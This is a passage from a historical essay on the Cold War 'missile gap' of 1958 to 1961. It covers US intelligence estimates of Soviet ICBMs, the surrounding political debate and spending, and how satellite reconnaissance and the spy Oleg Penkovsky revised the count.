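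The range of 140 to 200 reflected only the agencies' doubt about whether there was one plant or two. It did not cover the possibility that a plant was making few missiles, or that the Soviet Union was not building launch sites for them. The margin of about 18 percent either side of the middle therefore makes the estimate look more precise than it was. The wider range in the requirement calculations, 225 to 470, made it obvious how little the drafters knew about the missile.

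Howard Stoertz explained in his 1968 review, preserved by the CIA, why failing to find launch sites did not lead the estimators to widen their range. American intelligence could not effectively watch the large areas where the Soviet Union might put missiles, so the estimators decided that they could not treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles were deployed. The lack of evidence did not prove that the force was small, but it was a reason to include a small force among the possibilities.

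### The search for launch sites

Dulles ordered a new examination of the evidence soon after a hostile Senate hearing on the forecast in January 1960. The Air Force had to hand over its own list of suspected launch sites, which it had kept largely to itself. A working group from several agencies, led by an Army officer, then examined about 95 places.

Parkinson and Potter report the results, which were ready in early April. The group confirmed one launch site, the test range at Tyura Tam. It classed no other sites as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined. It found the evidence for the rest doubtful or negative.

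Roland Inlow of the CIA used information from American contractors about building missile sites to estimate that deploying 500 missiles on the schedule in the earlier estimates would employ up to 500,000 construction workers, along with many factories. The agencies could explain why they had not seen the launch sites, because the U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. They had more trouble explaining why they had seen no signs of so many people at work.

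That spring, in an update on Soviet missiles printed by the State Department, the agencies said that an "exhaustive re-examination" had failed to establish how many ICBMs the Soviet Union was producing. They still believed that series production was under way. Nearly three years had passed since the first flight, most of the tests had succeeded, and tests had become more frequent since early 1959. They thought this made Khrushchev's claim of mass production more credible. But these facts concerned the missile's development, which nobody disputed, and could not establish whether the Soviet government was about to deploy 150 missiles or four.

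### Programmes A, B and C

The agencies issued their next forecast, NIE 11-8-60, on 1 August 1960. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the State Department's printing of its conclusions, reports that the agencies again calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack SAC, but found the results "too various to provide a reliable basis for estimating Soviet ICBM force goals". Six months earlier, the same kind of calculation had partly supported what they called the critical feature of their estimate.

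The estimators were right to stop using the first-strike calculation as evidence of Soviet aims. They kept it to work out how dangerous a given number of missiles would be, a purpose it suited much better. The Air Force objected to this change as well, because it still believed the Soviet Union was seeking decisive superiority.

The agencies could not agree on a single range because they had no common method for estimating the Soviet goal. The estimate described three possible Soviet programmes and recorded who believed in each. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum written for the CIA's Robert Amory, gives the figures for mid-1961.

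| Programme | Supporters | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 | Threat to SAC's air bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Director of the CIA | 150 | 400 | High assurance of severe damage to most bases late in 1961 |
| B | Air Force | 200 | 700 | High assurance of severe damage to most bases by about mid-1961 |
| C | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | No date given |

The State Department and the Joint Staff placed the Soviet programme between A and B. Altogether the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. That is probably true of many of them, but it doesn't show which were right.

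The Army had the best arguments. Its intelligence chief argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He saw no sign that the Soviet Union had produced more ICBMs than it needed for testing. The Navy doubted there was enough information even to say that the first ten operational missiles had been ready in January 1960. Both services nevertheless favoured a projection of 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, more than 12 times the true number. It was easier to argue that the others had too little evidence for their figures than to propose a figure close to zero.

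Under either programme A or B, the Soviet Union could begin to threaten SAC's air bases at the start of 1961. It would have high assurance of severely damaging most of them by about the middle of that year if the Air Force was right, and about six months later if Dulles was right.

Under programme C, the Soviet Union could devastate the main American cities at some point in 1961, but it would not have 200 launchers until mid-1963. By then the United States planned to have its 90 hardened missile sites, and according to the February calculation, attacking every American target would require 1,630 of the best missiles. On the Army and Navy's count, the Soviet Union would therefore probably have missed its opportunity to disarm the United States.

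The timing of the danger mattered for decisions the government had to make in 1960. If the danger would arrive within a year, only quick measures, such as keeping more bombers in the air, could help. If the hardened sites would be ready first, the United States could simply finish building them.

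## Public alarm, the 1960 election and defence spending, 1958–1961

The estimates were secret, so few Americans outside the government knew that the intelligence agencies disagreed about programmes A, B and C. Most people heard about Soviet missiles through leaks, speeches and newspaper columns, which often gave one alarming number without the estimators' reservations.

### How the numbers got out

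The Gaither panel finished its top secret report in November 1957. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, some of the report's conclusions soon leaked to the press, including its alarming view of Soviet ICBMs.

In August 1958, the month of Symington's letter to Eisenhower, another Democratic senator, John F. Kennedy, spoke about the missile gap in the Senate. His speech, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (Kennedy, 1958), put the gap's most critical years at 1960 to 1964. It quoted General James Gavin's warning that the Soviet lead in missiles would place the United States "in a position of great peril". Kennedy accepted that the country would still have enough weapons to annihilate the Soviet Union, and asked whether it could use them after a Soviet first strike. This was the right question, but his answer depended on the inflated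 Soviet count.

The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop went much further. In October 1959 he cited classified intelligence that the Soviet Union would have as many as 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, compared with 130 for the United States. Four months later the Air Force, whose forecast was the highest of any agency's, expected the Soviets to have 640 by mid-1963, but they actually had 91.

Some of the leaked material was genuine. Several National Intelligence Estimates included the Air Force's dissenting view that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack so heavily that "the United States as a world power would cease to exist". The National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a chapter from a CIA history, reports that this view circulated widely in Congress and leaked to the press. Newspaper readers could easily mistake it for the agencies' agreed judgment.

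Authorised briefings could be frightening too. Gerald Ford, the future president, sat on the House subcommittee that handled the CIA's budget. He recalled that Dulles and his colleagues would "paint the most scary picture possible", and said he had not believed it.

### Three hundred missiles

On 19 January 1960 General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, gave the controversy its most quoted number when he told the Economic Club of New York that 300 ballistic missiles could almost wipe out the American nuclear striking force in 30 minutes. Only about half would have to be ICBMs and the rest could be shorter-range missiles, according to a press report in Papers Past, *U.S. General Warns Of Soviet Strength*.

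A force of about 150 ICBMs was within the agencies' forecast for mid-1961. With the values of p that fit the February estimate, that force would hit about 55 of SAC's 63 bases if it had the best missile, and about 37 if it had the worst. Power's claim was therefore reasonable if the missiles were accurate and the attack was a complete surprise, but too strong otherwise.

Power also said that the Soviet Union would still have to rely mainly on bombers if it attacked that day, and that the United States had a large enough margin to deter it. He worried about the period before the country had radar that could reliably warn of missiles. Until then, he wanted an airborne alert, with some armed bombers in the air at all times.

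Power (1964), in *Thomas S. Power Oral History Interview*, remembered the number as 100 missiles, all delivered accurately. The two figures may be compatible, because the February estimate required three of the best missiles for each soft target, or 300 for 100 targets. Power said the attack was hypothetical and that the Defense Department, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had all cleared the text. Thomas Gates, the new Secretary of Defense, still told him the speech had caused more trouble than anything else that had happened to Gates in Washington.

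### Gates and the 3-to-1 lead

Power spoke while Gates was trying to reassure Congress. Gates's predecessor, Neil McElroy, had said that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. In January 1960 Gates explained that this ratio was based on how many missiles the Soviet Union could produce and had never been a prediction. The agencies had now estimated how many it probably would produce, and Gates no longer expected such a large Soviet lead.

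The House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1961* (1960) records Gates conceding, at a hearing on 13 January, that the Soviet Union might have a "moderate numerical superiority" in missiles at times over the next three years, with the difference greatest in 1962. People often leave out this concession and summarise his testimony as a denial that there was a gap. He did deny that the Soviet lead would amount to a "deterrent gap". Even a surprise attack with every Soviet missile, he said, would leave too much of the American retaliatory force for the attack to be rational. He added that this would hold even if the Soviet Union built more or better missiles than expected.

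Democrats were suspicious of a forecast lowered at the start of an election year. Rovere (1960), in *The Missile Gap*, reported that some of them talked of refusing to confirm Gates until he showed that his new methods were not political. Lyndon Johnson, the party's leader in the Senate, became convinced that the report was objective, and the Senate confirmed Gates unanimously. Dulles then testified behind closed doors, and several senators afterwards described his view of the missile gap as bleak.

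Dulles and Gates could have agreed on every number. Gates was asking whether a Soviet attack would make sense, while Dulles had to describe a force that might soon threaten SAC's bases. Gates may also have been using the advance copy of the estimate, which lacked the final text's warning about those bases.

Symington accused the administration of manipulating the estimate to mislead the public. The senators mainly objected that Dulles had changed the basis of the estimate from what the Soviet Union could do to what it probably would do.

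### Why the yardstick matters

Planners need two forecasts of an opponent's forces, for different decisions. One is the most the opponent could build if its government made the greatest possible effort. The other is what it probably will build, which also depends on a judgment of what that government wants.

The upper limit matters most when a response takes a long time. Gates told a U.S. Senate hearing in March 1960 that a hardened missile took about 30 months from decision to operation (*Investigation of Key Aspects of Space, Missiles and Other Defense Programs*, 1960). If the Soviet Union could add several hundred missiles in 18 months, and the United States waited to see them before building hardened sites, it would be exposed for a year or more. Waiting is safer if the early signs of a large programme are easy to see, or if a quick measure such as an airborne alert can protect the force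 in the meantime.

The upper limit is a poor basis for the 3-to-1 ratio, however, because the ratio compared what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build. The United States could also have built more. General Bernard Schriever, who had led the Air Force's missile development, told the senators that a prompt decision could increase the number of American ICBMs ready in 1962. A fair comparison would have used either capacity or probable programmes for both countries.

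Daniel Ellsberg, who interviewed Power, also said that assuming a large enemy force may be prudent when deciding what to buy but can make a president too timid in a crisis. Power compared the two problems to taking photographs with different lenses. A planner needs one lens for decisions that will affect the force in two, five or ten years, and another for deciding what to do today. This was good advice, but people used one number for both purposes in the public debate.

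The senators also had a fair complaint about how the agencies made the change. The agencies had adopted a new definition and used new evidence at about the same time, so an outsider could not tell how much each had lowered the forecast, and the lower number did not necessarily mean that the Soviet Union had become less dangerous.

The charge that Dulles had shaped the number to help the White House has much less support. The new forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high. Stoertz recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the agencies had largely agreed while they were estimating the earliest possible dates, and began to disagree when the method changed. He said elsewhere that Dulles had his staff prepare a chart to prove that "we had not cooked the books for the election".

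### Eisenhower's secrecy problem

Eisenhower distrusted the missile figures largely because the forecast of Soviet bombers had proved so wrong. He also thought it could be a mistake to buy a weapon too early. According to the State Department record of his meeting with Symington, he argued that rushing a promising design into production could divert engineers to fixing faults that a little more development would have avoided, and he gave the M-47 tank as an example. Gates later defended the size of the early ICBM force in a similar way, telling senators that the administration had chosen to move on to newer missiles that would be more mobile, more dispersed and harder to destroy.

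The president could explain this reasoning in public, but he could not reveal the U-2 evidence that had discredited the bomber gap. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and he kept them secret from the American public until the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. His caution also limited the intelligence he received. Bird and Bird write that he halted the flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for an arms agreement.

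Publishing the photographs would probably not have ended the argument. If Eisenhower had announced that they showed no missile bases, his critics could have replied, correctly, that the planes had not photographed the whole Soviet Union. The historian Tim Naftali said at the JFK Library that a president without very good intelligence could not safely tell the country that an adversary was bluffing, especially while that adversary was making threats over Berlin.

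Secrecy may have kept more from American voters than from Khrushchev. John Prados, another historian at the event, said the Soviet Union had recruited William Whalen, an Army officer who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates.

### What Kennedy was told

Kennedy won the Democratic nomination in July 1960 and ran against Vice President Richard Nixon. In one of their televised debates he claimed that the Soviet Union had made a breakthrough in missiles, and predicted that it would have more of them than the United States between 1961 and 1963. The evidence doesn't fit either of the two common accounts of this claim very well. One is that Kennedy had no access to the intelligence, and the other is that he kept campaigning on the gap after officials told him it did not exist.

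Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the first story on the basis of a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower. On 23 July Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours at Kennedy's home in Massachusetts, on subjects including Soviet missiles and long-range bombers. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

Day also writes that CIA analysts were arguing for no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs, which would make Kennedy's claim look dishonest. The estimates of the time do not support so low a forecast. On 1 August, nine days after the briefing, the director projected 150 on launcher by mid-1961. According to the National Security Archive chapter, Dulles stayed very close to the National Intelligence Estimates when he answered Kennedy's questions, so Kennedy would have heard that the Soviet Union was likely to have well over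 a hundred ICBMs within a year.

Kennedy's other briefings did little to correct this. Midway through the campaign he visited SAC headquarters with Symington and Senator Henry Jackson, and asked about the missile gap. Power later said that Dudley Sharp, the Secretary of the Air Force, had ordered him by telephone not to discuss intelligence, war plans or anything controversial. Power admitted that his answers must have seemed "rather bland". Dulles saw Kennedy again on 19 September, but for only about half an hour, and his notes list the Soviet space programme and several trouble spots but not the missile count. The White House at first refused Kennedy's request for a briefing from Gates, then approved one by the end of August.

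Nobody in Washington knew that the Soviet Union had only four missiles on launchers, so no official could have told Kennedy. Kennedy's claim about missile numbers was close to what Gates had told Congress in January. But Gates thought the retaliatory force would remain adequate even if the Soviet Union had more missiles, while Kennedy doubted that the United States would still be the strongest military power by 1963.

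Kennedy's own beliefs are harder to establish. In a statement quoted at the JFK Library, he said that he wanted to avoid conflicting claims about dates and numbers, and that if the country had to err, "I want us to err on the side of security." He evidently knew the figures were doubtful. As president, he joked in a conversation he secretly recorded that he was one of those who had spread the myth, "a patriotic and misguided man". The joke suggests that he had been sincere, although it was also the most convenient thing for him to say. He probably believed there was some gap and had little political reason to question the evidence.

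Rovere had predicted in February that defence would be the most discussed issue of the campaign and one of the least important, because voters could not tell which expert to believe. He also reported that political forecasters thought Nixon almost unbeatable. Kennedy won by such a small margin that almost any issue could have made the difference, and no one can show that defence did.

### Spending on missiles

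Missile spending had begun to rise steeply before the debate over a missile gap began. At the March 1960 U.S. Senate hearing, the committee's counsel, Edwin Weisl, read out the Defense Department's figures for intermediate-range missiles and ICBMs.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Finally programmed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 41 | 159 |
| 1956 | 159 | 526 |
| 1957 | 859 | 1,401 |
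| 1958 | 1,937 | 2,150 |
| 1959 | 2,391 | 2,946 |
| 1960 | 2,523 | 3,303 |

The annual programme had grown almost ninefold by the end of fiscal 1957 in June 1957, before the Soviet ICBM test. It more than doubled again over the next three years. The alarm after Sputnik probably added to this later growth, but Eisenhower had started the build-up well before then.

Weisl asked how officials who had underestimated their own missile budget six years running could forecast the Soviet programme three years ahead. The question was a good one, but his inference that they might also be underestimating the Soviet Union was doubtful. Some of the budget increases came from decisions to expand the American programme. Where missiles cost more than expected, Soviet engineers may well have had the same difficulty, which would be a reason to expect fewer Soviet missiles.

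### Protecting the force and enlarging it

In early 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $910 million for the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace Power… Today and Tomorrow* says the money was mainly meant to speed up SAC's dispersal and alert, speed up missile programmes, and build warning and air defence systems sooner. Like most defence spending over the next three years, the request covered both protecting existing weapons and building more.

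| Measure | Scale | Effect on the retaliatory force |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal and ground alert | Original construction programme nearly finished by January 1960 | Protects existing bombers |
| Airborne alert capability | $142 million in fiscal 1960, $85 million requested for 1961 | Protects existing bombers |
| New B-52H and B-58 bombers | More of both in the 1961 budget | Adds weapons that are easy to destroy on the ground |
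| First Atlas squadrons | Operational from 1959, on soft sites | Adds weapons that are easy to destroy |
| Later Atlas and Titan squadrons | First Titans due in summer 1961 | Adds weapons that are hard to destroy |
| Polaris submarines | 12 funded in full and parts for three more, if Congress approved the 1961 request | Adds weapons that an ICBM cannot target at sea |
| Minuteman | Due by mid-1963 | Adds weapons that are hard to destroy |

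By September 1960, a third of SAC's combat-ready force could take off within fifteen minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command*. This readiness protected the force against attack by bombers as well as missiles.

The money for an airborne alert paid for spare engines, spare parts and training, so that SAC could keep B-52s in the air during a crisis. Gates and the Joint Chiefs saw no need to fly a full alert in normal times. The Navy's leaders largely agreed. *Dope* (1960), a memorandum of 2 February from the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations to senior officers, cited the Air Force's public claim about 300 missiles and concluded that SAC should fly the alert when relations with the Soviet Union were strained. According to a copy at the National Security Archive, SAC could support eight aircraft per wing. With the 14 heavy bomber wings planned for mid-1961,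 that would be 112 aircraft, about a fifth of the roughly 550 B-52s in service in 1960.

The two years' funding for the flights came to $227 million, while the defence budget for 1961 alone was $39.3 billion. The flights were a cheaper way than new missiles to guard against an uncertain threat. The government could stop them if the threat turned out to be small, whereas it would have to maintain a missile base for years.

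Hardening made a missile much more useful for retaliation. *U.S. Confidence In Attacking Strength*, a May 1959 press report in Papers Past, said that the Soviet Union would need 200 missiles to destroy one hardened base with ten launchers, even if its missiles carried five-megaton warheads and were 70 percent reliable. At 20 missiles per launcher, the attacker would use up far more missiles than it destroyed. Gates admitted that the first ICBM squadrons would not be hardened, because hardening every site would have delayed them. The soft Atlas sites therefore raised the American missile total sooner, but gave Soviet planners more easy targets.

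Soon after taking office, in a special message to Congress on 28 March 1961, Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines, which would bring the total to 29, and for the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles twice as fast. He also wanted half of SAC's bombers on fifteen-minute ground alert instead of a third.

Estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were still very uncertain that spring. A CIA paper of May 1961 gave 100 to 150 as the highest number of launchers that fitted the evidence, but said that a strict reading could put the number below 50. Putting more bombers on alert was a sensible response to that uncertainty, and submarines were the least vulnerable weapons the country could buy. But each submarine carried 16 missiles, so the ten extra submarines also added 160 missiles to the American force. There was a case for having some Polaris submarines whatever the Soviet count, but the case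 for building so many so quickly was much stronger if the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of ICBMs.

### Budgets or caution

Fred Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that the Air Force had a vested interest in the highest estimates of Soviet forces it could plausibly argue for, because they justified more American bombers and missiles. The early 1960 hearings fit this account. General White of the Air Force asked for more B-58s and rapid development of the new B-70 bomber. Admiral Burke wanted more Polaris submarines for the Navy, and General Lemnitzer wanted airlift and modern equipment for the Army. Contractors had interests too, as Lanphier's position at Convair showed.

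The requests for bombers are the best evidence of self-interest, because they did not follow from the threat. If Soviet missiles could destroy SAC on the ground, the obvious remedy was to protect its bombers or get them into the air. Buying more bombers for the same vulnerable bases would have helped very little, as RAND had calculated in 1956.

The people who raised the alarm could still be sincere. In the recorded White House conversation, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". An officer who has spent a career preparing for surprise attack, and will be responsible if one succeeds, has reason to fear a low estimate more than a high one. Lyndon Johnson made a similar argument at the March hearing, saying that the country would lose only money if it built defences it did not need, but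 could lose everything if it failed to build those it did.

Johnson's argument is strong for spare engines and alert crews but weaker for hundreds of new missiles, because the Soviet Union might respond by building more of its own. The harm would then go beyond the money spent. The argument also includes no limit on how much to buy.

Power is hard to place on either side of the dispute. In 1961 he urged Kennedy to resume flights over the Soviet Union to find out how many missiles it had, although the result might weaken the case for a larger SAC. This suggests that he cared about more than his budget. But when Kennedy later asked why he wanted another hundred missiles, Power answered that the United States lacked concrete information about Soviet intentions and always would. Photographs could not reveal intentions, so his argument would have justified another hundred missiles however many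 the Soviet Union had.

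## How satellites and a spy corrected the count, 1960–1961

The U-2 flights that General Power wanted Kennedy to resume had found no Soviet ICBM bases outside the test range. But the planes had photographed too little of the country to show that there were none.

### What the U-2 missed

In August 1959 the Hyland panel of missile experts called U-2 photography the only reliable means of finding launch sites. In CIA's *Annex to the Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel on Status* (1959), the panel urged the government to give the flights the highest national priority and to photograph the rail lines in the Ural area soon. It cared about railways because the SS-6 missile was too bulky to travel far by road.

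Other search methods did much worse. According to the CIA's *Utilization of Aerial Reconnaissance to Determine the Status of the Soviet ICBM*, they had missed a new missile launch area that the U-2 then photographed, and an extensive programme of anti-aircraft missile sites in the Urals.

In July 1960 CIA analysts worked out how much of the Soviet Union the U-2 had covered since January 1959 (CIA, *Visual-TALENT Coverage of the USSR in Relation to Soviet ICBM Deployment*, 1960).

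| Area | Share with usable U-2 photographs |
|---|---|
| All Soviet territory | 7.5% |
| Land suitable for ICBM sites | 13.6% |
| All railways | 11.5% |
| Railways in the eight priority search areas | 8.5% |
| Land in the eight priority search areas | 3.6% |

Five of the eight priority areas had no usable photographs. The CIA analysts thought the railway figures were the most meaningful. Western travellers had ridden about a third of the rail network in the same period, but the analysts estimated that they had made useful observations along only 7 percent of it. A train passenger sees one side of the track, often in darkness or bad weather, and Soviet security men were likely to harass foreigners near anything sensitive. Because so much ground had not been observed and probably few missiles had been deployed so early, the analysts found it "not surprising" that nobody had identified a site.

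More U-2 flights would have extended the coverage only slowly. The figures came from four missions. At that rate, photographing all the suitable land once, with no overlap, would have taken about 29 missions, and the CIA flew only 24 over the Soviet Union in four years. Soviet radar had tracked the U-2 from the beginning, so every flight risked a diplomatic protest and another halt.

On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off to photograph the test range at Tyura Tam, the northern port of Severodvinsk and suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The Soviet Union shot down his plane near Sverdlovsk and captured him, which ended U-2 flights over the country. Parkinson and Potter write in Bird and Bird that the mission, if completed, would have identified launch facilities at both Plesetsk and Yur'ya. It might also have linked Yur'ya to a second type of missile, and so cast doubt on the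 assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely.

However, the photographs might not have calmed anyone at first. They would have been the first proof of ICBM sites outside the test range, and the Air Force could have argued that finding two on one flight suggested there were many more.

### Film from orbit

The U-2's replacement was already close to working. Eisenhower had approved Corona, a secret satellite programme, in February 1958. The government publicly called it Discoverer and described it as a series of scientific launches. Kenneth Greer describes the programme in an internal history that the CIA (1995) later declassified.

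Corona sent its photographs back to earth on film. A camera in orbit scanned the ground and wound the exposed film into a capsule. At the end of the mission the capsule separated from the satellite, a small rocket slowed it, and it fell into the atmosphere behind a heat shield. A parachute opened, and an Air Force plane trailing a hook tried to catch the capsule over the Pacific.

Almost every step failed at some point. Richard Bissell, who managed the project for the CIA, complained that engineers never got a failed satellite back to examine. They had to infer the fault from its radio signals, and they learned that they were wrong when another satellite failed.

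The fourteenth Discoverer satellite, launched on 18 August 1960, was the first to return film. It made 17 orbits, seven of them over territory closed to the West, and a pilot caught the capsule near Hawaii on his third attempt. The film covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. On it, photo interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites, but no direct evidence about ICBM deployment.

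The next three missions produced nothing. One capsule sank before a ship could reach it, one satellite failed to reach orbit, and on the third mission the film broke almost at once. In December 1960 a capsule came back with the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site. Ed Proctor's missile task force at the CIA then wrote its first report based on satellite photographs, which assessed an installation at Plesetsk.

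The early pictures had a ground resolution of about 40 feet, much coarser than the U-2's and too coarse to show much of a missile on its pad. But American analysts expected an ICBM complex to spread over many square miles, with rail spurs, support buildings and pairs of launchers miles apart. Even so, complexes were hard to identify with certainty. According to Bird and Bird, the agencies did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 site until another satellite photographed it in 1962.

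By early August 1961 the United States had attempted 17 Corona missions with cameras. Only four had returned usable film, but Greer writes that they had covered nearly half of the area of interest.

### How much an empty photograph proves

Bird and Bird argue that the agencies had to prove a negative and could do so only by covering every potential launch site. This is true if "proof" means certainty. But partial coverage can show that a large force is very unlikely, even when it provides little evidence about a small one.

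Suppose that cameras have photographed a share c of the places where a site could be, and that an interpreter who has a picture of a site recognises it with probability d. The chance of finding any one site is then cd, and the chance of missing it is 1 − cd. If there are N sites, and finding one has no effect on the chance of finding another, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − cd)^N

The table applies the formula to two searches, using illustrative numbers. The coverage figures are close to the real ones, but the recognition rates are guesses. The rate for the satellites is lower because their pictures were coarser.

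| Operational sites | Chance that the U-2 misses all (c = 0.1, d = 0.9) | Chance that satellites miss all (c = 0.5, d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 34% |
| 12 | 32% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 0.9% | about 1 in 56 million |

An empty search is weak evidence on whether there are three sites or none, but much stronger evidence against 12 if coverage is as wide as the satellites'. Imagine an analyst who is 80 percent sure that there are 12 operational sites and otherwise expects one. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should weight each possibility by how likely the search would be to find nothing if it were true. The analyst should still be about 59 percent sure of the 12 sites if the U-2 finds nothing, but only about 7 percent sure if the satellites find nothing.

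On these numbers, if 50 launchers stood at 50 separate sites, the chance that the U-2 would miss them all was less than 1 percent. If they stood at 12 sites, the chance was about a third, so the U-2 flights were much weaker evidence against a force of that size. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to group its launchers, and in June 1961 they estimated that 50 to 100 would stand at 10 to 15 complexes. The State Department's intelligence chief similarly argued that the Soviet Union could have many more launchers than expected without having many more sites.

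The formula assumes that each site is a separate chance to make a discovery, but sites can also cluster, and a single bank of cloud can hide several. If all the sites lie in one region, and a satellite with 50 percent coverage photographs either the whole region or none of it, the chance of finding nothing is at least 50 percent however many sites there are.

Concealment lowers d, the chance of detecting a given site. If camouflage cut the satellites' recognition rate from 60 to 6 percent, they would have about a 22 percent chance of missing all 50 sites. Kaplan writes in Bird and Bird that some officers on SAC's intelligence staff gave briefings to show that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If missiles can be hidden that well, d is close to zero, and no number of photographs without missiles can be evidence that there are none. But the SS-6 would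 have been hard to hide in such places because it weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas, and each missile needed enough propellant to fill at least five large rail tank cars.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which had made up most of the agencies' list of suspected launch sites. Satellites helped because they could photograph those places. Ruling out a suspected site removes part of the evidence for a large force, whereas a photograph of an empty stretch of railway elsewhere adds only a little evidence against such a force.

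As coverage improved, analysts became willing to conclude that missile sites did not exist solely because the photographs showed none. In the volume published by the CIA, Greer quotes a 1968 intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, and explains that analysts could be so definite only because they were confident that Corona would have shown any that existed.

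### A second missile and a Soviet colonel

On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash the day before. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the area around the Tyura Tam test range from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, a centre of missile production. The range then stopped testing for three months. Over the following months secret sources reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. A new type of ICBM had blown up at Tyura Tam on its first test.

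The missile, which American intelligence later called the SS-7, used liquid fuel that crews could store in it, and it needed far less equipment than the SS-6. Its existence mattered for the count because analysts had forecast a large SS-6 force partly on the grounds that they saw no sign of a successor.

Parkinson and Potter write that launches in February and March 1961 confirmed the new missile. The agencies were less sure at the time. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, which they approved on 7 June 1961, described 10 ICBM tests in the first four months of the year, of which only six reached the target area. Earlier tests had succeeded about 80 percent of the time. The estimate said that redesigned parts or inexperienced crews might explain the drop, and mentioned only a "possibility" that some of the launches involved a new missile. It projected that a new ICBM would not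 be in service until about 1963.

The other new evidence came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who offered his services to the West in August 1960. American and British officers first met him in April 1961. A report of 16 May records his view that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme when it hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy served the party's aims.

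Penkovsky was well placed, and he went on to supply thousands of pages of secret military documents. Still, analysts who had no other evidence could reasonably hesitate to cut an estimate on one man's word. A government hiding a large force might send someone to say that it was small, although this would have fitted badly with Khrushchev's boasts, which made the force sound large.

The June estimate contains similar reports from secret sources, but only in a footnote. According to these reports, senior Soviet missile officers said the government magnified each success to suggest it had hundreds of ICBMs, which was "idle talk" for the time being. In response to Penkovsky's first report, Roland Inlow of the CIA, who had spent three years on the problem, reflected that the evidence for Soviet production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

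Penkovsky's report and the satellite pictures were more convincing together than separately, because it would have taken two unrelated mistakes for both to point wrongly to a small force. The satellites could have missed hidden sites. Penkovsky was well placed and might have known about such sites, but he could have lied or repeated gossip.

### McNamara's briefing and the June estimate

On 6 February 1961, less than three weeks after taking office, Robert McNamara told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. Newspapers reported this the next day. Kennedy, who had made the gap a campaign issue, told a press conference on 8 February that the Defense Department had not yet completed a study that could settle the question.

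McNamara was right, but more certain than the evidence allowed. Only two satellites had returned usable film by then, and Penkovsky had not yet met his Western contacts. In a draft briefing note of 14 February, preserved by the CIA, Sherman Kent admitted that "we do not know precisely how many ICBMs" the USSR then had. The agencies still disagreed widely in June.

| | Launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
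|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Later count | 4 | 38 | 91 |

They agreed that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site beyond the test range. According to the main text, either American coverage was too limited and Soviet security too good, or the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles. The text left open which explanation was right, and its range was based largely on a "sense of the tempo" of the programme.

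Army and Navy intelligence took the lack of evidence seriously. They argued that launch sites for so large a missile would be major construction projects, so the search should have detected them if there were many. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or alongside operational ones. The likely prototype for the ICBM did not appear there until 1960 and was probably not finished until the end of that year. This was the best argument in the estimate because it combined the unsuccessful search with positive evidence about timing.

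The Air Force thought it had reasonably good evidence of missiles in at least six areas, with another 20 under consideration. Its intelligence chief wrote that, given Soviet secrecy and the gaps in coverage, the United States could not expect to identify more than a small part of the programme. This was a fair objection to treating a few photographs as conclusive. But he added that if some of the suspected areas proved mistaken, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", reasoning that would let the estimate stand even if every suspected area were ruled out.

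The main text was also wrong about at least one site. It counted Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural as operational since about January 1960, but Soviet crews had abandoned Polyarnyy Ural in 1959.

Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, wanted the estimate to include the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers. He thought 200 much less likely than 100, but argued that officials needed to know they could not rule it out. His request was sensible while the evidence was so thin. According to the CIA estimate, about 50 launchers were enough, as in 1960, to attack the 25 main American urban areas. About 100 would give moderate assurance of severely damaging SAC's air bases, and about 200 would give the same assurance against the soft and partly hardened ICBM sites as well.

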